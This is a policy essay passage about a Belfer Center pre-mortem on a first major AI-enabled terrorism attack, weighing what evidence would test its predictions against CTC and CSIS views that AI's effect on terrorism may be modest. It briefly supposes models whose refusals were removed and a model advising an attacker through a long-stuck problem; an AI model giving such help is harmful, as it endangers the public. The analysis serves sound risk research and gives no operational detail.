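In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur. These are useful because people in this debate make many claims about future models without saying what would prove them wrong.

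Only an attack can test predictions about how an attack will happen, so several years without one would not refute them. An attack could reveal whether the attacker had training, whether the model was open or closed, and whether somebody had removed its refusals. These details would be relevant to the disputes about novices and open weights, but a single attack could be unusual.

It would also be hard to show that the model had made the difference. Chat logs on an attacker's computer would be as inconclusive as the bomb manuals investigators found in the 1990s. Better evidence would be a record of someone who was stuck on a problem for months, solved it with a model's advice and then succeeded. Failed plots would be informative too, particularly if the plotters had followed a model's wrong instructions.

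Other terrorism researchers expect less change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Both views would be less plausible if there were a series of plots in which untrained people got much further with biological weapons than earlier plotters had. They would gain support if plotters still used AI mainly for propaganda after models as capable as Mythos 5 were free to download, although that could also mean that few people wanted biological weapons to begin with.
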